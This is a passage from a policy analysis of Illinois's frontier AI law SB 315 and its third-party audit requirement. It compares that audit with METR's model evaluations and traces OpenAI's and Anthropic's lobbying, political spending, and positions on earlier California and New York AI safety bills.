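OpenAI has also accepted outside scrutiny, though the closest equivalent to an audit focused more on a model than on the company. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning), and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

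Both companies also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with Google and Meta. METR said this gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had.

| | Illinois audit | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and make its disclosures? | Does the evidence support the claim that risk is low? | What can the model do? |
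| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The internal risk report | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning and questionnaire answers |
| Control over publication | Developer must publish, but may redact on set grounds | Anthropic could veto or redact | OpenAI had to approve |
| Required by law | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |

The Illinois audit asks an easier question than METR did, but the company cannot legally refuse it or suppress the whole report.

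### Who could do the work

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to test records and internal controls, and have the staff to do it every year. They would need help to judge from a log whether a company had tested a frontier model properly. Specialists such as METR and Transluce understand the models, but their work is research, which is different from auditing several very large companies every year.

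Money is becoming less of an obstacle for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The trade groups' worry about thieves targeting auditors is plausible. METR also disclosed two security incidents that year, and in one of them attackers stole a key for access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

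Independent auditors may be harder to find. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and thinks METR might have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

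Illinois applies a looser test, because the Act bans only financial interests. Friendships would not disqualify an auditor, though the audit report would have to disclose any conflicts. The Act partly answers Gyges's complaint about authority by requiring a developer to give its auditor the necessary materials, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for how such audits should work. Its contributors include staff of METR, Transluce and AVERI, where Miles Brundage works. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as checking a developer's safety claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Illinois mainly requires audits to check claims.

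Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to non-public information and make them less reliant on what the company says. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. An Illinois auditor may get the documents needed for second-level work, but the clause doesn't require the same breadth.

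Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. Illinois does not require cooling-off periods, standard contract terms, or monitoring between audits.

The Act's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" does not solve the problem of standards. Accountants have general rules for checking non-financial claims, such as the international standard ISAE 3000, which covers matters like planning and evidence. These rules could help an auditor decide how many test logs to read, but they don't establish what a good test of a dangerous model looks like.

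Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit AI risk rigorously. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to treating a clean audit as proof of safety, but a weaker one to checking whether a company ran a test on the date it promised.

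Several bodies could fill the gap before 2028. NYU's center suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the auditors.

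### What an audit might cost, and what skipping one would cost

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of an Illinois audit. As a rough guide, ten auditors working full time for three months would put in about 5,200 hours, which comes to $2.6 million at an assumed $500 an hour. If the developer's staff spent as many hours at the same rate, the total would be about $5 million. The real figure could easily be half or several times that.

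In May 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its current sales projected over a year, had passed $47 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $5 million in about 56 minutes. For a developer just over the $500 million threshold, the same amount would be about 1% of yearly revenue, a noticeable expense. For Anthropic, money is probably less scarce than the time of the safety researchers who would have to explain their work to the auditors.

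The largest fines are even smaller. At the same pace, Anthropic would bring in the $1 million maximum for a first violation in about 11 minutes and the $3 million maximum for a later one in about 34. On the assumptions above, a first audit would cost more than the maximum fine for skipping it. The attorney general could seek separate penalties for separate failures, such as skipping the audit and not publishing a report, but the total would still be tiny for a company this size.

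The fines are therefore unlikely to be what makes OpenAI and Anthropic comply. Both asked legislators to pass this law, and openly ignoring it would damage their credibility in every other state where they lobby. Anthropic may soon have public shareholders to consider as well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company has filed an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Investors might take a published list of material deviations more seriously than an 11-minute fine.

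### How far the law binds its two supporters

The audit changes less for Anthropic than for OpenAI. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' published commitments in December 2025, Anthropic had already committed to outside compliance reviews about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Illinois audit closely resembles these reviews, but the law also sets conditions on who may do them, requires the company to publish the report, and prevents it from dropping the practice.

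OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework. On the December evidence, it endorsed a duty it had not taken on voluntarily. The score may be out of date, because OpenAI has since published a new framework written to fit the three states' laws. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which said little about the bill, had promised even less outside review.

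The law does not specify what either company must promise. Anthropic's August report lists changes made since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. From 2028, Anthropic will still be able to make such changes if it publishes and justifies them, and the auditor will then check the company against the new thresholds.

Anthropic has also voluntarily promised much more than the Act requires. In a September statement quoted by Gyges, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would help assess how Anthropic trains its models and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Illinois would require Anthropic to continue this arrangement only if the company wrote it into its framework, in which case the auditor could report a failure to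 honor it.

The audit requirement could end before the first audit takes place. Wilson Sonsini thinks the requirement may leave the Illinois law more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws, though the firm considers a challenge far from certain. If one succeeded, Anthropic would still have its own promise of compliance reviews about once a year, though it could change that promise. OpenAI had made no equivalent promise in the framework scored in December 2025.

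## Whether self-interest explains the endorsements

An audit would cost OpenAI and Anthropic very little relative to their revenue, so their support for one does not establish whether either company puts safety ahead of profit. Five explanations are plausible, and each would have led the companies to do different things besides endorsing the bill.

| If the company mainly wanted to... | ...one would expect |
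|---|---|
| raise its rivals' costs | duties that hurt competitors more than itself |
| avoid stricter rules or new lawsuits | support for the mildest bill available |
| shape a future federal law | support for matching state laws that Congress could copy |
| win public trust before selling shares | popular positions that cost little before the sale |
| make AI safer, as it says | steady support for rules that are bad for its business |

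The evidence best supports the view that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 as a template for federal law and that Anthropic endorsed it out of concern about safety, though a commercial interest in looking safe would lead Anthropic to do much the same things. There is least support for the view that either company wanted to burden its rivals.

### How regulation can serve the companies it regulates

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, firms offer politicians votes and money in return for subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors. They often win because each firm has a lot at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to bother fighting.

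SB 315 contains no subsidies or price controls. The closest thing to a barrier is the disclosure statement that a large developer must file before operating in Illinois, but the Act states no grounds on which the state agency could refuse a company that files and pays. Most of the organized industry also opposed the bill, which would be unusual if it were a favor to the industry.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a burden it also bears. Suppose a rule adds $1 to one firm's cost of making each unit and $3 to its competitor's. If the market price then rises by $2, the first firm earns $1 more on every unit it sells. It can gain this way even if the competitor stays in business.

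Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how groups with different motives can support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers benefited because the bans closed legal shops for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law that the bootleggers wanted. In Illinois, Secure AI and other safety groups made the moral case. A critic who casts OpenAI and Anthropic as the bootleggers has to identify what the two companies gained.

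### Which rivals the law burdens

The Act's main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the competitors it burdens are mostly Google, Meta and xAI. The Act counts affiliates' revenue, and Elon Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report on political spending from the watchdog Campaign Legal Center. All three competitors can afford an audit at least as easily as OpenAI and Anthropic.

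The audit also doesn't fit Salop and Scheffman's mechanism, because its cost doesn't depend on how many queries a company answers. A charge on every chatbot query might push up a competitor's prices, but a fixed bill of a few million dollars a year gives Google no reason to charge more. A fixed cost can still discourage newcomers, but a company that trains a frontier model has probably already spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, and it will not need an audit until its revenue passes the threshold.

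A stronger version of the self-interest argument applies to Anthropic. It had already committed to yearly compliance reviews, while its competitors had promised less, so the law requires the least new work from Anthropic. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company, and might expect to look good when every large developer has to publish an auditor's report.

But auditors check each developer against its own framework, so a competitor that promised less could still get a better audit report. A company trying to embarrass careless rivals would have asked for a common standard.

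### The capture charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of self-interest came before the Illinois bill. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

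Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied later that month that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements.

Amodei's answer on start-ups is convincing, and it also applies in Illinois, since a start-up that builds on Claude has no duties under SB 315. Sacks was right that Anthropic had a large part in the spread of state laws. It lobbied for them and helped negotiate the text in Illinois. But lobbying for a law is regulatory capture only if the law serves the company at the public's expense. Sacks's theory that it would do so by crushing small competitors doesn't match the bill's text.

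Regulatory capture could still happen later. Developers write the frameworks and choose the auditors, and the state agency will probably depend on the companies' experts to understand what it receives. If OpenAI and Anthropic teach Illinois what a good audit looks like, the standard may suit them very well. The Act allows this, but the risk of later capture is weak evidence of what either company intended in May 2026.

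### Avoiding stricter rules and new lawsuits

Any benefit the companies got from SB 315 probably came from its mild terms. Politico wrote that the state laws OpenAI favors have "relatively few regulatory teeth" and expose it to little new liability for catastrophic harm. Transformer called SB 315 "not a particularly burdensome bill" and took the two endorsements as a sign that the companies did not expect compliance to be hard.

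The Illinois General Assembly expressly ruled out a new right to sue, and Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law does the same. California's law has no such provision and lets employees who work on safety risks sue over retaliation. According to Schweikert, Illinois's May amendments clarified that the bill created no civil liability. No public evidence establishes that Anthropic, which was involved in the amendments, asked for this one.

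The audits could also affect lawsuits under existing law, though it is hard to say which side they would help. A company with a clean report could argue that it took reasonable care, while a family suing after a disaster could use a report that listed a missed test. A company that mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would want something more like SB 3444, the liability shield that OpenAI had supported and then disowned.

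That history makes this explanation stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. After backing the shield, OpenAI endorsed the milder of the two bills on frontier developers. Anthropic opposed the shield and testified for the stricter bill, HB 4705. A company looking for the lightest rules would not have done that unless it was confident HB 4705 would fail.

OpenAI's acceptance of the audit counts against the explanation, since the company could have asked Illinois to copy California's law and stop there.

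### Whether modest rules will become permanent

Jonathan Iwry worries that modest rules will get "locked in", but he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. He told Schweikert that SB 315 was a positive development and reflected a practical decision to do what was politically achievable. But he said that even the companies that build these systems seemed unable to predict or control them reliably, so transparency, testing and auditing should be "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability".

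Lock-in could happen without anyone planning it. Once developers have built their compliance programs around three matching laws, every change to those laws will burden them, and they will say so. Legislators who have voted for a "historic" safety law have less reason to return to the subject. Lock-in would be most certain if Congress copied the states' rules into federal law and barred the states from adding to them.

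So far the rules have become stricter, since Illinois added audits within months of New York leaving them out. This record is short, though, and comes from a period when Congress was not acting. Iwry's worry about stability is also more serious for OpenAI's plan than for Anthropic's, because matching laws would produce that stability.

OpenAI could have good reasons for wanting its plan, and Anthropic might not get what it wants. Either way, the effect of the endorsements would depend more on what Congress and other states do next than on the companies' motives.

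### The federal template, the share offerings and the staff

In interviews and essays, Chris Lehane has openly explained OpenAI's interest in shaping a federal law. That interest also accounts for the timing of the company's endorsement, since it turned to the states only after Congress had stalled.

The hope that Congress will use SB 315 as a template explains less about Anthropic's endorsement. When it made a second donation to an AI policy group in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of a dangerous model. SB 315 doesn't grant that power, so Anthropic would be undermining its own goal by calling for it if it wanted Congress to copy the Illinois law and go no further.

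Both companies also had a reason to care about their reputations. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report from the summer, said both were planning massive share offerings later that year. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Supporting a safety law was an easy way to look responsible, especially since the first audit reports would come out well after the planned sales.

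xAI is a useful comparison here. In late May, its owner SpaceX was also planning a share offering, which Transformer described as potentially record-breaking, yet xAI said nothing in public about the bill. So a coming sale does not by itself lead a developer to endorse safety laws. Anthropic had also been endorsing such laws since 2025. The offerings may have made the endorsements more attractive, but there is no direct evidence that they caused them.

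OpenAI's own staff were a more immediate audience. An employee told Transformer that colleagues had raised concerns about the company's policy actions with the global affairs team and had confronted Lehane at a tense meeting in May. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees had also expressed disappointment about OpenAI's support for the liability shield.

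AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so they have a business interest in keeping their researchers content. Trying to keep them content is also one way that researchers' concerns about safety can influence a company's lobbying. Pressure from staff could explain OpenAI's change of position between April and May at least as well as the share offering does.

### Whose money is in politics

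Stigler expected industries to pay for what they want from the state, and people linked to both companies have spent heavily on politics. Most of the money that can go to elections came from individuals. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates.

| Source | Recipient | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Company money, with a ban on election use |
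| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Personal |
| OpenAI | Super PACs | None, by its own account | None |

Leading the Future is a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 to oppose politicians who want stricter AI rules. Its main super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Nearly all of that money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

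On June 1, OpenAI tried to distance itself from its president's donations. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future is personal. It also says OpenAI does not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations".

OpenAI and the Leading the Future network are less separate than that suggests. Lehane advised on setting up the network, though OpenAI says he has no current role. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded him and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to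 Build American AI.

These statements are hard to reconcile. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman, since he also said that Leading the Future funds his group, and Brockman is one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, so the statements cannot be checked against public records.

Build American AI's position on SB 315 doesn't settle the question either. It endorsed the bill only after the legislature had passed it, when the endorsement could no longer help. The group appears to have followed OpenAI's new policy, but the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had opposed the bill. Build American AI may have waited until it could please one donor without hurting the other.

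Not all of OpenAI's employees side with its president. Fearn reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter Leading the Future. Their donations total less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave.

Anthropic gave $20 million of company money in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has its own affiliated super PACs. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that Anthropic had forbidden the use of the first donation for election ads, though many news outlets had assumed it would pay for them. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors.

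In the meantime, politicians and other donors may have thought the group had more to spend on elections than it did. The gift can also help with elections indirectly. Tax rules let this kind of nonprofit spend money on elections as long as that isn't its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly as much of other people's money on elections. It had plenty of other money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that only $20 million of the total to the end of June came from Anthropic.

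The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic has also set up an ordinary political committee, AnthroPAC, to which each employee can give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

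Totals for "the AI industry" usually hide these differences. Campaign Legal Center puts donations by AI companies and a few key individuals at more than $180 million. That is a fair measure of the industry's influence, but not of what OpenAI or Anthropic spent.

### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $23 million on ads and other messages for and against him, according to WYSU. Spending by all AI and technology groups totaled more than $29 million.

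Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from safety-side groups that supported him. Some counts may include in that figure the $3.3 million spent for Bores by a super PAC that Chris Larsen started. Larsen is a cryptocurrency billionaire whom Fortune (2026) identifies as an Anthropic investor.

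Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23 by just over 4,000 votes. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law, and he told both companies in his victory speech that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May partly because the bill matched New York's law, which was awkward because Leading the Future, a network that OpenAI's president funded, was still trying to end the career of that law's sponsor, Bores. After spending millions against him, the network endorsed the New York law too. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group opposed SB 315, told Rogelberg that the ads against Bores were partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

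If Kovacevich is right, the attack on Bores and the endorsement in Illinois could be part of one strategy of supporting legislators who negotiate with the industry and running attack ads against those who don't. But that requires Brockman and OpenAI to have acted together, which OpenAI denies. It is equally possible that Brockman and the company's lobbyists wanted different things.

A spokesperson for Leading the Future told the New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). Kovacevich also thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's work on state laws. But it launched months before Public First, so if Anthropic started the fight, it did so by lobbying.

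The two networks' spending achieved little. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores, and then largely avoided close races in the general election. After the November vote, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans the super PACs backed had lost.

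### How far the evidence separates the motives

The federal template best explains OpenAI's endorsement. The company gives this reason itself, and it fits both OpenAI's turn to the states and its preference for matching laws. A wish to avoid stricter rules probably played a part, because a common standard also limits what each state requires. The template does not explain why OpenAI accepted the audit. Public opinion, pressure from staff, real concern about safety, or a judgment that the audit requirement would pass anyway could each explain that, and there is not enough public evidence to distinguish between them.

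Concern about safety best predicts Anthropic's actions. The company opposed a liability shield it could have used, supported the stricter of two Illinois bills, and promised outside reviews before any state required them. Its political donations are also evidence of this concern, but weaker evidence than their size suggests, because $40 million is about seven and a half hours of sales at the revenue rate Anthropic reported in May.

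Anthropic's reputation for safety also has commercial value among customers, recruits and future shareholders, so Anthropic would have done most of the same things if it had built its brand on caution for purely commercial reasons. Concern for safety and commercial interest would favor different positions on a rule that clearly hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, but SB 315 contains no such rule. An example would be a mandatory delay for models with strong hacking abilities, imposed when Anthropic had the strongest one.

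## The companies' positions on earlier California and New York bills

SB 315 was mild enough for both companies to support at little risk. Three earlier state bills were stricter, at least in their first versions: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Each required outside audits at some stage, but Illinois's audit requirement was the first to become law.

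| Bill | Audit clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yearly from 2026 | Opposed the bill | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | From 2030, cut before passage | Asked for another way to comply | Endorsed the bill after the cut | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yearly, cut before passage | Welcomed a law aligned with California's | Had doubts about the bill, then welcomed the law | Signed, December 2025; amended, March 2026 |

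### SB 1047 and its duty of care

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, sponsored SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Its final text mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing that cost over $100 million. The bill required developers to secure such a model against theft before training it, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the later safety frameworks.

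The bill also included two rules that Illinois SB 315 lacks. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million, compared with $1 million and $3 million under SB 315. The attorney general could also have sought damages. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its protocol compared with those of developers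 of similar models. A weak protocol would therefore have been a legal risk, while under SB 315 it makes the audit easier to pass.

The audits would have begun on January 1, 2026. An earlier set of amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have started them in 2028. The procedure was much the same as in the Illinois Act, including the redacted public report.

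But an auditor under SB 1047 would also have had to check compliance with the duty of care. In the earlier example of the simulated attack on a power company, an Illinois auditor had to pass a developer whose model completed nine of the ten stages, while an SB 1047 auditor would have had to consider whether releasing that model without safeguards was reasonable. Under SB 1047, but not the Illinois bill, a state agency would have written binding rules for these audits and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report.

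### What the companies wrote about SB 1047

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that regulation of frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that weapons risks are a national security matter, and that if states competed with the federal government for scarce experts, neither would have enough. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon suggested that states work on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

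Kwon did not mention audits. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is a little too strong, because Kwon did object to having state bodies enforce safety protocols. But since he objected to state enforcement and barely discussed what the rules required, a better-drafted state bill would not have satisfied him.

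On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning state lawsuits over a company's precautions before any disaster had happened. The company said nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law. It had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

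It proposed a different design:

1. Developers publish a safety protocol, but the state does not decide what goes in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state mainly checks that companies have a protocol and are honest about following it. It can also step in against an imminent catastrophe.
3. If a catastrophe does occur, and a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability even when someone else set the disaster off.

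Anthropic called the third part the core of the proposal. Courts do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack using one of its laptops, because the maker could not realistically have prevented it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, and so owes the public a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

The first two parts describe the later California, New York and Illinois laws fairly well. None of those laws includes the third.

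The legislature accepted many of Anthropic's proposed changes and rejected many others. On August 21, the same day as Kwon's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic (2024) added that it was not certain of this, and it did not endorse the bill in the letter.

Amodei still had several worries, including the audits. He feared that they might bring back the early enforcement Anthropic had argued against, because the state agency would write binding rules for auditors and auditors would have to judge "reasonable care". He also feared that badly done audits might miss the parts of the bill that mattered most for safety. Elsewhere in the letter, though, he listed outside auditors among the ways to make regulation adaptable, so Anthropic's reservations were about this audit clause rather than audits in general.

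Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting in part that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. But a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold.

### SB 53 and the lost audit

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of academics and other experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in July added outside audits, based on the group's advice to use third-party assessments.

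The audits lasted less than two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the September 5 text, lists their removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". They would not have started until 2030 anyway. The same round of changes:

- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
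- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- replaced public disclosure of risks from internal use with confidential summaries for the state.

The Illinois Act seems mild in large part because of the concessions in this list. Illinois copied California's text after opponents had weakened it in negotiations, so Illinois legislators did not have to make most of these concessions themselves.

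The lobbying was also similar to the later lobbying in Illinois. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The committee's summary does not list OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent.

### OpenAI's alternative to SB 53

OpenAI had written to Newsom on August 11, while the audit was still in the bill. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if the developer signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it already had a federal testing agreement. Under this proposal, it would have counted as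 compliant with California's law from the first day.

There is a reasonable case for the idea, since Europe's code already demanded much of what California was considering.

The proposal required developers to sign another framework but not to follow it. If a developer signed the European code in August and then skipped a required test in November, European officials might act, but under Lehane's wording California would still have to treat the company as compliant. A federal testing agreement is an even poorer substitute, because SB 53 was mainly meant to inform the public about what developers do, and such an agreement need not make anything public. A better draft could have required developers to keep following the other framework and to publish the information SB 53 called for.

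nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique on Substack, called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", which means shopping for the most convenient regulator. "Arbitrage" fits the text of the proposal, whatever OpenAI's motive. The company did not ask for no rules at all, but it did ask to choose which rules would count.

California gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. Its law lets a state agency recognize federal rules that meet set conditions, but has no equivalent provision for the European code. Under New York's later version, a federal rule can replace only the duty to report incidents. The rule must be at least substantially equivalent to New York's, and breaking it counts as breaking state law. Illinois SB 3444 revived the broader idea by accepting European commitments or federal testing in place of its own conditions.

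### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. The version of the bill without audits was dated three days earlier. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill. The company still wanted improvements, and Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* mentions the computing threshold and more detail about testing, but not audits.

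SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had requested in 2024. Companies decide what their frameworks contain, and the state enforces requirements that they publish the frameworks, be honest and follow their own plans. The deadline for reporting most incidents is 15 days, which Anthropic had proposed in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

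### The subpoena to Nathan Calvin

While the legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin made this public on X in October 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill, writing that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its litigation with Elon Musk but also demanded documents about SB 53.

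Calvin said that Musk had nothing to do with Encode's work on the bill and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied on X that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief that sided with Musk on a central question, OpenAI's plan to restructure. He said that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and that subpoenas to outsiders who join a legal fight are routine. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on making it consistent with other standards.

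Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about funding. It doesn't explain the request for documents about SB 53 as well, since the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's structure and not California's safety rules. That doesn't prove OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, because litigators often ask for more than they need. But whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that receives such a request has to pay for lawyers and worry about its private messages, and other groups thinking of criticizing OpenAI could see that.

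Alex Goryachev says on his personal blog that OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. This is roughly right on a narrow reading. In his letter to Newsom, Lehane asked for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI, but he did not ask Newsom to reject it.

### What happened to New York's audit

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in the Senate in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. It changed a great deal in a year:

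| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum penalties, first and later violations | 5%, then 15% of computing cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
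| Protections for employees who report risks | Yes | No | No |

Published accounts disagree about the audit requirement. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's note, says that the Act required an annual audit when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, and that it was unclear whether later amendments would keep that requirement. The NYU Stern center also says the legislature passed an audit requirement. Others have written that a single audit remained.

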